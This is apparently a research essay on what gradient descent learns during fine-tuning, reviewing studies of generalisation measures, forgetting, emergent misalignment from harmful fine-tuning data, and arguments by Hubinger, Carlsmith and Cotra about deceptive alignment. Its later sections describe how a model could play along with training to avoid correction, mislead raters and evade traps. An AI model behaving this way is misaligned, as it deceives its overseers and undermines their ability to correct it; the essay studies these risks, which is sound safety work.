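Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures. They trained 2,187 image networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters, such as learning rate, depth and weight decay. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, at which point nearly all the networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly. The networks still differed in their generalisation gap, the test error minus the training error.

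A good measure should be higher for the network with the larger gap. Jiang and colleagues checked this for every pair of networks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair wrongly, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. They also calculated a stricter score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single choice and averages the results. A measure based only on depth would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

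| Measure | τ | Share of pairs ranked correctly, ignoring ties | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 54% | 0.052 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | 37% | −0.279 |
| Steps from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.088 | 46% | −0.016 |
| Sharpness (best version) | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 86% | 0.487 |

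Sharpness measures how easily a small change to the weights raises the training error. The best version scales each change to the size of the weight, and it did slightly better than the noisy copy of the right answer on the stricter score. Weight norm had almost no predictive value. Distance and step count did worse than chance, because networks whose weights moved further or that took more steps to train tended to generalise better.

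Much of this may come from the training settings. Greater distance went with better generalisation most strongly when the networks differed in learning rate, weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A higher learning rate, for instance, may both move the weights further and improve generalisation, without the distance having any effect. Jiang and colleagues tried to control for this by calculating how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two of the training choices are known. In the worst case, distance and step count each removed about 1% of the uncertainty, weight norm 0.4% and the best sharpness measure 5%.

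These results are consistent with the claim that gradient descent finds the nearest fit, because that claim is about the different solutions available to one network, while Jiang and colleagues compared different networks. In the two-weight problem from the first section, gradient descent moves 0.45 from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and 0.89 from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.2). If the true weights are (0.6, 0.2), only the run that moved further generalises perfectly, even though each run ended at the fit nearest its starting point.

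Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance. A measure that is right in nine settings out of ten and always wrong in the tenth has a good average but is a poor theory of why networks generalise. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair differed in one respect, such as depth, width or the number of training examples. For each such difference, they recorded how often each measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. Every measure was wrong every time in at least one setting.

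Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, and those based on norms did best when only the learning rate changed. None reliably predicted the effect of depth. Width was hard to study because it changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons exceeded random variation between runs. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues didn't filter out this variation and used dropout in most of their networks. The averages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, and differences like these can change which measures look best.

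Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can predict error without causing it. Multiplying the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes its norm ten times as large without changing any prediction. The norm predicts error only because of how the training procedure chose the weights, so it may not do so under a different procedure.

Even a perfect predictor of the generalisation gap couldn't show which feature a network uses if the features also coincide in the test data. In the film-review experiment, it would give the same score to a model that follows the rating and one that follows the word "review".

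### What a fine-tuned model forgets

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change in the model that predicts how much worse it gets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either labels (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards (reinforcement learning). At similar scores on the new task, the models trained with rewards kept most of their performance on other tasks, while those trained with labels lost much more.

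The measure that worked best was the change in the model's outputs. If $\pi_0$ gives the base model's output probabilities and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model's, the forward KL divergence on an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the base model's outputs with the fine-tuned model's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over inputs from the new task, so it requires no data from earlier tasks. The reverse divergence swaps $\pi_0$ and $\pi$.

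To compare measures, they trained a three-layer network to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, which meant that many different output distributions could score perfectly. For each measure, they fitted a curve relating it to the loss of accuracy on clothing and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in that loss that the curve explains.

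| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Change in activations (two versions) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights (three versions) | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71. The figures for weights and activations come only from the small network, and the three measures of weight change didn't include plain Euclidean distance. Still, large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused some, which we might expect if different directions in weight space affect the outputs by very different amounts.

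Shenfeld and colleagues also checked a claim that reward training changes only a small share of the weights. They found that the small share came from rounding, because many updates are too small to change a number stored in a 16-bit format. With 32-bit weights, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the two kinds of training differ because reward training uses outputs the model already produces. Suppose any even digit counts as correct, and the base model sees a handwritten 2 and gives a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.4 to odd digits. If we keep only its correct answers, the probabilities become 5/6 for "2" and 1/6 for "4". They prove that this is the closest perfectly accurate distribution to the base model in reverse KL, at a divergence of about 0.74 bits. Labels could instead teach the model to answer "4" every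 time, which is just as accurate but has a divergence of 3.3 bits.

They tested this by calculating the closest perfectly accurate distribution for the digit task and using it to generate labels. The network trained on those labels forgot even less than the one trained with rewards, so forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned. On the science task, methods that trained on the model's own current outputs stayed closer to the base model than methods that didn't, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

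By their theorem, reward training converges to the perfect solution nearest to the base model in reverse KL. The proof treats training as repeatedly reweighting the model's outputs and fitting the model to the result, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate. In the earlier example, two rewarded behaviours start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 and have separate logits. The nearest solution keeps the ratio at 100 to 1, but with one unrewarded alternative, exact gradient descent raises it to about 2,900 to 1 by the time 99% of outputs earn the reward. Among the rewarded outputs, this increases the divergence from the base model only from 3.31 to 3.32 bits. So a model can be almost as close as possible to the base model and still have nearly lost a rare behaviour.

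Experiments on other language models also found less forgetting with reward training, but they only partly support KL as a predictor. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Training Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game with labels from a larger model raised its score by 25.5 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reward training raised the score by 60.4 points and caused no drop on other tasks. The contrast was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B on following instructions, where training on labels caused a drop of 5.6 points and reward training a drop of 0.2. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reward training usually made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own current outputs protects it from forgetting, but they report that the link between KL and forgetting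 didn't always hold.

One of their comparisons is hard to explain by the choice of labels alone. They sampled answers from the initial model and trained on the correct ones. By the argument above, such answers come from the nearest perfectly accurate distribution, yet the models still forgot much more than those trained with rewards. Generating new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample, at the high learning rate these runs needed, moved the models away from the distribution that produced the sample. If so, we would have to measure the trained model's KL divergence rather than infer it from the labels.

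KL also can't predict which of the four film-review rules fine-tuning will learn. All four give the same outputs on both kinds of training prompt, so they have the same KL divergence from the base model on those prompts. A preference for small output changes can distinguish solutions that answer the training prompts differently, as in the digit task, but not rules that differ only on other prompts. To distinguish those, we need to know how a change on one prompt affects the outputs on another.

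### Where harmful fine-tuning spreads

Emergent misalignment offers a test of such predictions, because a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data gives harmful answers to some unrelated prompts but not others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, which prompts would get harmful answers. They fine-tuned six models, with 14 to 32 billion weights, on insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset.

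Their measure is distance in the base model's activations. They averaged the activations for the training prompts, then calculated one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the activations for each test prompt. They used 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model told to be evil could give a harmful answer. Another model then rated each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful it was.

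Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers in all 12 cases, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't already producing more harmful answers.

The correlation of −0.73 was calculated across groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. If ratings depend linearly on distance plus independent noise, a correlation of only −0.22 across single prompts becomes −0.71 across averages of 20. The measure may therefore predict ratings well for kinds of prompt but much less well for any particular prompt. For each case, they also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although the pattern appeared across many layers.

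The kernel account from the section on distance suggests why activations would matter. Suppose that training changes only a linear readout from activations $h$, and that each of $n$ training examples pushes the output up by about the same amount. One gradient step then changes the output on a new prompt $x'$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h(x') \cdot h(x_i) = n\,h(x') \cdot \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the centre of the training activations. The habit spreads furthest to prompts whose activations point the same way as the centre. Li and colleagues trained all the weights, so this is only a rough guide. It also predicts a larger effect on prompts with larger activations, which is what they found in two versions of Gemma, Google's open model.

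In the Gemma model trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance between activations gave the opposite prediction to cosine distance, apparently because it mostly tracked the size of the activations. In the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which might make harmful answers easier to give. Closer prompts were not more open-ended for insecure code, and distance still predicted the ratings there.

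The effects of small wording changes were harder to predict. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to eight questions or paraphrased them, the ratings changed a lot, but their average correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A fitted direction in the activations did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. However, they fitted it using the fine-tuned model's ratings on other prompts, so this method requires training the model first.

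Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with two other ways of making a model behave badly. On a broader set of prompts, four models fine-tuned on insecure code had correlations between −0.64 and −0.86. Telling the base models to be evil instead gave correlations from −0.66 to 0.69, and showing them eight harmful answers gave correlations from about 0 to 0.77. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. But a model could also learn a persona that it adopts more readily when a prompt resembles its training data, and this would produce the same correlation.

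### Whether harmful models share a direction

If different harmful datasets all lead gradient descent to the same internal change, that change might be a solution that gradient descent learns easily. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report evidence of a shared change in the weights. Across several narrow harmful tasks, the weight changes from fine-tuning had high cosine similarities and lay in shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models with weights partway between those of two harmful models were also harmful. They conclude that fine-tuning on different tasks leads to the same set of directions in the weights.

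High similarity between weight changes is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. But the similarity could reflect something other than harm, such as a shared style of question and answer. Researchers could test this by checking whether harmless training data in the same style leads to a less similar change.

The in-between models are weaker evidence for shared directions. In the kernel regime, outputs are linear in the weights, so a model halfway between two others gives the average of their outputs. If both give harmful answers to a prompt, the halfway model should too, even if the two weight changes are at right angles.

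Li and colleagues dispute a related finding by Soligo and colleagues, who extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of several harmful models and found that these directions were very similar. Li and colleagues repeated this with datasets in more varied formats. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In Qwen, the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as computer code was 0.46.

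They also removed each direction from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice, to see whether it became less harmful.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.28% |

A direction that controls harmful answers in one model can have the opposite effect in another with the same base model. This test covered one pair of datasets, and removing a direction may also disturb other behaviour. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

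Arturi and colleagues compared weight changes, while Li and colleagues compared directions in activations, and similar weight changes don't guarantee that every extraction method will find similar directions. Both sets of findings could be right if datasets in similar formats lead to similar changes. But the results on insecure code fit poorly with the idea of a universal direction for harm, which training on every harmful dataset finds because it is the easiest for gradient descent to learn.

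Response length is another superficial property of the data that can distort how many examples a behaviour seems to take to learn. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating phases of risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched.

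They also checked at each step whether the LoRA weights kept moving in the same direction or turned, because earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment. The weights turned at around step 200 of the first phase, but the model's behaviour didn't change then, and later phases had many turns whether the model was becoming better or worse. The evidence comes from one base model and mainly one dataset, so it may not rule out such a link elsewhere.

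### The results side by side

None of these studies compares all five measures on the same fine-tuning runs. None calculates how many bits it takes to specify the competing solutions, so they measure description length only through extractability, which uses a code for the labels. The table includes the earlier tests of extractability and of weight norm in grokking.

| Measure | Study | What it predicted | Taken before training? | Result |
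|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the initial weights | Jiang and colleagues | Generalisation gap | No | τ = −0.263, worse than chance |
| Weight norm | Jiang and colleagues | Generalisation gap | No | τ = 0.073, near chance |
| Steps to a loss of 0.1 | Jiang and colleagues | Generalisation gap | No | τ = −0.264, worse than chance |
| 24 measures, including norms | Dziugaite and colleagues | Direction of change in the gap | No | Each always wrong in at least one setting |
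| Change in weights | Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting | No | $R^2$ of 0.34–0.58 in a small network |
| Change in outputs (forward KL) | Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting | No | $R^2$ of 0.96 in a small network and 0.71 in language models |
| Distance in activations | Li and colleagues | Which prompts get harmful answers | Yes, but with the layer chosen afterwards | Average correlation of −0.73 for groups of prompts; failed for small changes of wording |
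| Turns in the path of the LoRA weights | *An Emergent Mirage* | Start of misalignment | No | No consistent link |
| Weight norm needed for a given logit size | Varma and colleagues | Whether a network returns to memorising | Yes, on separately trained networks | Correct for small enough datasets, though the starting weights also mattered |
| Relative extractability | Lovering and colleagues | Counterexample rate needed | Yes | Correlations of −0.50 to −0.82 |
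| Relative extractability | Cruz and colleagues | Reward when the features conflict | Yes | Expected trend across six pairs of features |

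## How arguments for concept reuse change measures midway

Arguments for concept reuse tend to assume that a solution that is cheap by one measure is cheap by the others. Written out in full, the optimistic argument goes like this:

1. The pretrained network already represents a concept that we want it to act on, such as honesty.
2. So a solution that uses the concept is short to specify.
3. So a small change to the weights reaches it.
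4. So gradient descent reaches it in a few steps.
5. So a few training examples are enough.
6. So fine-tuning will find it.

People rarely state all six lines. More often they start from line 1, call the solution "simple" or "easy", and conclude line 6. But each "so" in the full argument is an inference from one measure to a new one, and any of these inferences can fail.

### Where each step can fail

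A network can contain a concept without having a short description of it. *Alignment By Default* gives an extreme case. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people contains all the information about their values, but anyone using those values as a goal would still have to specify which patterns of molecules they correspond to. Language models are more promising because they may represent a concept as a single direction that takes about 20 bits to name. Line 2 then follows if the network also has a mechanism that can act on the concept. However, the word "review" has a short name too, so a short description is an advantage only if the rival solutions have longer ones.

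The "double every weight" example showed that a short description can require a large change to the weights. Two features can also have equally short names but very different strengths. Suppose the output is $0.1a\theta_a + b\theta_b$, where $a$ is the intended concept and $b$ is a proxy that always coincides with it in training. To produce an output of 1 when both features are 1, $\theta_a$ alone would have to move from 0 to 10, but $\theta_b$ alone only from 0 to 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches a solution in which $a$ contributes about 1% of the output. The step from line 2 to line 3 therefore requires that the network represent the concept strongly, as measured in the optimiser's metric.

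The number of steps depends on how steeply the loss falls along the way. When a model rarely received a reward, a logit that had to rise about three times as far took 76 times as long. Line 4 therefore holds only if the training signal is strong from the start, which happens when the data contain the correct answers or the model already acts on the concept fairly often.

For line 5, a few examples may be enough to fit the data but not to distinguish the concept from a proxy. Distinguishing them requires counterexamples that make up a large enough share of the data to affect gradient descent. A low step count doesn't guarantee that the data include any counterexamples.

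The last step fails when a concept is easy to learn alone but has a stronger rival, as grammatical features did in most of the RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues tested. The argument needs the further premise that the concept beats every rival, including combinations of rivals, on the data actually used.

It's possible to make the argument with one measure throughout. Suppose the network stays in the kernel regime, training uses squared error, the output starts at zero, and several features with strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ always coincide in training. Each gradient step changes a feature's weight in proportion to its strength, and the effect of that weight on the output is also proportional to its strength. Feature $i$ therefore supplies a share

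$$\frac{f_i^2}{\sum_j f_j^2}$$

of the final output. When the features conflict, the concept determines the behaviour if its squared strength is larger than the sum of the squared strengths of the features that oppose it. A concept of strength 3 would outweigh eight rivals of strength 1, but not ten. This argument is valid, and researchers could check its premises before training. But it applies only when the network's features hardly change and we know which ones compete.

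### Wentworth's window

Wentworth expects line 2 to hold because he thinks many concepts are what he calls natural abstractions. The concept "tree", for instance, summarises the information about a tree that matters far away from it and leaves out the positions of its molecules. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it predicts better by using such summaries. In some networks, a single neuron or direction responds to trees. In *Alignment By Default*, he gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

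So far, "simple" refers to description length, with the pretrained network taken as given. Wentworth then argues that a system trained on data about what people want "can easily score well by directly using that embedded human values model". This shows that a good solution is available, but not that gradient descent will reach it before the alternatives, and he doesn't claim that it will. He gave this route only a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned system, even if the simple representation exists.

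Wentworth adds a condition that is missing from the six-line argument. Data about what people want come from an imperfect process, such as ratings by people who make mistakes, and a model could learn to predict that process instead of what people want. The data have to be good enough to show that human values help predict the labels, but noisy enough to hide the details of how people produced them. He warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both requirements.

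The ideal Bayesian learner from the section on sample count might favour a pointer to human values only within a limited range of sample counts. Suppose a crude rule, such as "give answers that sound friendly", is 50 bits shorter than the pointer but predicts the labels worse by 0.1 bits per example. Suppose also that a model of the rating process is 1,000 bits longer than the pointer but predicts better by 0.01 bits per example. The learner then favours the crude rule up to 500 examples, the pointer from 500 to 100,000, and the model of the rating process after that.

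Now suppose that the network already represents the rating process too. Concept reuse then shortens the description of this unwanted solution as well, so that pointing to it takes only 3 bits more than pointing to human values. The learner switches from the crude rule to the rating process after about 480 examples, and human values are never the best choice.

### Hubinger's two cases

Pessimists also rely on concept reuse. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training will probably produce a model that performs well only to avoid correction, so that it can pursue a different goal later. People call this deceptive alignment or scheming. He starts with a simpler case: a network could classify objects by colour or by shape, and it always learns colour. He says that which one it learns is a question of "which one is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement".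 But the simpler rule may not be the easier one for gradient descent to reach.

The rest of Hubinger's argument treats these separately by considering two possibilities. Path dependence is high if similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what happens along the way, and low if they all end in roughly the same one. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites runs that fine-tuned BERT on the same data but sometimes generalised in completely different ways. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, where networks eventually reach an exact algorithm whatever they did earlier, and work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent produces particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Grokking is mixed evidence for it, though, since some of Varma and colleagues' runs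 ended in a mixture of memorising and generalising.

In both cases, he assumes that training is demanding enough for the model to understand exactly what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model that could result.

| Kind of model | How training produces it | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended goal built in | Perfects the model's early proxies before it understands how training works | The whole intended goal |
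| Points to the intended goal | Replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what developers want | A pointer that picks out the right thing in every case |
| Deceptive | Turns the proxies into long-term goals | Any long-term goal |

If path dependence is high, Hubinger asks how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance, which is closer to step count than to description length. He thinks building the goal into the model requires an unlikely order of events. A pointer to the goal is more plausible, but getting it exactly right may take a lot of training. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer is wrong if a person raised it.

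Turning proxies into long-term goals, by contrast, is a "really short and simple modification" in Hubinger's view. The model would then use its knowledge and reasoning to work out that it should play along with training, and its performance would improve at once. This argument reaches a different conclusion from the optimistic one, but both reason that the model already has the parts, so connecting them is a small change that gradient descent will make. "Make the goal long-term" is short in English, but Hubinger has no measurement of how far the weights would have to move or how the loss would change on the way.

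For low path dependence, he compares the entries in the last column of the table and concludes that the deceptive model is simplest, because almost any long-term goal will do. But training runs can all reach the same solution without it being the simplest one. In the linear model with squared error, path dependence is as low as possible, yet every run that converges ends at the fit nearest to the pretrained weights, and a different pretrained network would lead to a different fit. So path dependence can be low during fine-tuning even when the result depends strongly on pretraining.

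### Whether every small step has to help

Gradient descent follows the immediate slope of the loss, so a change with two parts may never begin if neither part helps without the other. The report *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) raises this difficulty for the idea that training could turn an honest model into a schemer. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and has developers who use standard methods.

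Scheming requires long-term goals and an understanding of the training process. Long-term goals alone may lower the reward, because the model gives up some performance now for the sake of something later. Let $g$ be the strength of the long-term goals and $s$ the model's understanding of its training, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the reward is

$$R = 10gs - g$$

The reward is 0 when $g$ and $s$ are both 0 and 9 when both are 1. But at the start, increasing $g$ lowers the reward and increasing $s$ has no effect, so training that follows the gradient stays where it is, even if the better solution is very close. Line 3 of the argument holds here, but line 4 fails.

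However, understanding may grow for other reasons. Hubinger expects models to learn about training because this helps them answer questions about machine learning and make plans in the world. In the example, once $s$ exceeds 0.1, increasing $g$ raises the reward, so training will strengthen the long-term goals. The outcome therefore depends on whether understanding or long-term goals develop first.

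Optimists reply that pretraining produces a safer order of learning. A language model starts fine-tuning with a good grasp of what it means to follow instructions, and developers can also state what they want in the prompt. Training then only has to point the model at a concept it already has, perhaps long before long-term goals appear. But this is a claim about how short a description the solution needs. Optimists who rule out scheming because training has to proceed by small improvements should also show that each small step towards the intended concept improves performance.

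### What "nearest" and "simple" mean

Carlsmith separates arguments about the path training takes from arguments about the properties of the final model. One path argument, which he calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story, starts with a model that understands its training but has a goal that doesn't yet earn full reward. Training then moves the model to the nearest goal that does. Since a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, the nearest max-reward goal might well be one of them.

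Even if schemers' goals are far more common than other goals, the nearest one may be only slightly closer when the space of goals has many dimensions. Suppose that the goals that earn full reward lie at random points in a space of $d$ dimensions. The typical distance to the nearest of $N$ such points is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If schemers' goals are a million times as common as other goals, the nearest one is 100 times as close in three dimensions. It is only 7% closer in 200 dimensions, roughly the intrinsic dimension of one of the fine-tuning tasks described earlier. Real goals won't lie at random points, and training that rewards honesty may start much closer to the goal of honesty than to most others.

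Among the arguments about the final model, the main one is that schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a chapter of the same report, calls such discussions "often problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how gradient descent would select for it. He distinguishes three meanings:

- **Re-writing simplicity** is the length of a program that carries out the model's algorithm. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the programming language.
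- **Parameter simplicity** is roughly the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm.
- **Trivial simplicity** is just a higher prior probability, which makes "simple solutions are more likely" true by definition.

Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because weights are a resource that training has to work with. If one part of a model uses fewer weights, more remain for other tasks, and the reward may rise. This argument is plausible for a network that is short of capacity but less convincing for one with weights to spare, since gradient descent itself doesn't penalise a solution for using more features.

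Carlsmith also estimates how much simplicity a schemer could gain. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer wouldn't save those parameters, because it needs to represent honesty to pretend to be honest. It might save the parameters needed to point to a more complicated goal. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits, which he treats as about 50 parameters.

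This estimate weakens the optimistic argument as well. If pointing to any concept takes at most about 50 bits, the intended concept has little advantage over a proxy that the network also represents.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how strongly training favours simpler solutions. It is negligible next to a trillion parameters. But for a Bayesian learner that halves a solution's prior probability for every extra bit, 50 extra bits make a solution about $10^{15}$ times less likely, which would decide the outcome unless the data favoured the longer solution. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but doesn't assume this himself.

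Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of assuming that training strongly favours simple goals whatever path it takes. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce a model with that goal, even if every task was about collecting gold coins. He doubts this, and the linear model gives a reason. If a feature for hydrogen is never active on the gold-coin tasks, training won't strengthen its connection to the output, however short its name is.

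### Speed as running cost

"Speed" in this literature often refers to a sixth quantity, the computation a finished model needs to produce an answer, as opposed to the number of updates needed to train it. Hubinger considers speed in this sense the one respect in which deceptive models do worse. A model with the intended goal can simply pursue it, while a deceptive one has to work out that pursuing it now will serve some other goal later. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to keep checking whether it could safely stop pretending.

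A solution can take little computation to run but many steps to learn, or the reverse. The 13-number updates that Morris and colleagues trained may have worked by making a model write longer answers. If so, a very short change increased the computation needed to run the model. An ordinary feedforward network runs all its layers on every input whichever rule it follows, so extra reasoning may carry no penalty unless layers are scarce. Hubinger accepts that model size usually sets a hard limit on computation rather than creating a gradual preference for less of it. The pressure to use less computation is more direct if developers limit how much reasoning a model can write out.

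Carlsmith roughly compares a schemer's extra computation with its gain in simplicity. He imagines a model that can perform up to 10,000 sequential reasoning steps on each input. If a schemer needs ten of these steps to decide to play along, it loses 0.1% of its computation. It could save at most 0.0001% of its parameters by not representing a concept such as honesty. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more.

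The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing their sizes can't settle the matter. We would need to know how much reward the model loses with 0.1% less computation and how much it gains with 0.0001% more free parameters. Carlsmith describes the calculation as initial and hazy, and thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter next to larger influences, such as when developers stop training. A schemer might also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of working it out each time, which would reduce the computation it needs but use some parameters.

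The same evidence can also be interpreted using different measures. Hubinger argues that a preference for speed would harm generalisation, citing translation models of different sizes, among which the smallest able to fit the training data had the worst test loss. He treats a small number of parameters as a sign of speed, while Carlsmith treats the number an algorithm uses as a measure of simplicity. These counts can differ, because a large network can use few of its weights for a given algorithm. Still, someone could cite the same experiment as evidence against a preference for simplicity.

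### Counting goals

Some arguments for scheming include no measure of how hard a solution is for gradient descent to learn. Their premise is that schemers can have many different goals, while only a narrow range of goals would make a model perform well without scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to overfit. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks often generalise well.

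This is a good objection to treating every solution as equally likely, and Valle Pérez and colleagues' results with random weights support it.

Carlsmith's summary is more cautious. It treats the large number of ways to get a schemer as a reason to take the possibility seriously in the absence of better evidence, and says this number mainly supports agnosticism about which solutions gradient descent favours. The fact that networks generalise shows that gradient descent favours some solutions over others, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty, because a successful schemer would also do well on ordinary test data. To say which goals gradient descent favours, Belrose and Pope would need a measure that ranks a schemer below an honest model, and Carlsmith would need one that ranks it above.

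A large number of possible goals can matter more for schemers than for an ordinary proxy. If schemers have 1,000 times as many possible goals and every goal is equally probable, a Bayesian learner starts with about 10 bits in their favour. Two counterexamples worth 6.6 bits each would outweigh the same advantage for an ordinary proxy. But a schemer gives the expected answer whenever it thinks it is in training, so there may be no counterexamples. Hubinger suggests setting traps in which a model seems able to get away with misbehaving. He expects these to catch some early schemers, but thinks training on the results would mostly teach a model to be more careful.

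### The best reply on each side

The pessimists' best reply to the optimistic argument is that a model that represents honesty probably also represents what raters approve of, and when raters make predictable mistakes, their labels fit approval better than honesty. This reply doesn't depend on a theory of what gradient descent learns easily. If raters mislabel 1% of 10,000 examples in a predictable way, an ideal learner gets 100 counterexamples to honesty, worth about 660 bits. More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, which is how Wentworth's window closes.

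Optimists can reply that gradient descent isn't an ideal learner and may respond slowly to rare exceptions, as it did in the two-feature model. If honesty has the stronger connection to the output when fine-tuning starts, a short run may end before the raters' mistakes have much effect. Pretraining can provide this head start. The RoBERTa models with the most pretraining needed the fewest counterexamples to prefer grammatical features. Hubinger himself doubts that models will learn to optimize for the reward signal itself, because it is complicated to specify in terms of what a model normally deals with.

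This reply relies on connection strength and step count, so it holds only for a particular length of training and rate of mistakes. It also needs evidence that the concept of honesty is more strongly connected to the output than the concept of approval is. Showing that the network contains a concept of honesty doesn't establish this.

Marks and colleagues (2026) similarly leave the measure unspecified when they claim that later training mainly selects and refines existing characters. Suppose that an honest character and one that flatters its raters both already exist and earn full reward. Selection could favour the one with the shorter description, the one that needs the smaller weight change, or the one that already appears more often. With reward training, frequency could decide the outcome, since a behaviour that starts out rare can stay rare even when it earns as much reward as a more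 common one.

### Cotra's experiment

Cotra (2022), in the *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, expects powerful models trained on human feedback to "play the training game". They would do whatever earns the most reward, including misleading the people who rate them. She describes a kind of experiment that would change her mind:

1. Researchers show that a pretrained model has a capability, such as recognising the colour red.
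2. They choose a form of reward training that should encourage the model to use it, for example by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object.
3. They predict that the model will do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects, because gradient descent finds this more natural.
4. They run the training and the prediction turns out to be correct.

Cotra would want to see many successes of this kind in different domains. She thinks a capable model would earn the most reward by playing the training game. Anyone who expects a model not to play it is therefore claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short of the best solution. They should then be able to predict other cases where it does.

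"More natural" could refer to any of the measures, so the training data determine which one the experiment tests. If the two colours always appear together in training, seeking purple earns as much reward as seeking red. Researchers could then test relative extractability or the relative strength of the two features. Cruz and colleagues' experiments with extractability came close to this. But when the training data had no counterexamples, their proxy could earn full reward, so learning it wouldn't show that gradient descent had failed to reach full reward.

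Cotra's reasoning requires a harder version of the test, in which seeking purple earns less reward than seeking red. Suppose a red object stands next to a purple one half the time, so a model that heads for purple earns about half the possible reward. Distance and description length rank solutions that fit equally well, so without an added penalty they can't explain why training would end with a worse one. The most likely explanation is that training stopped before the better behaviour took over, as could happen in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 2, so this version mainly tests step count.

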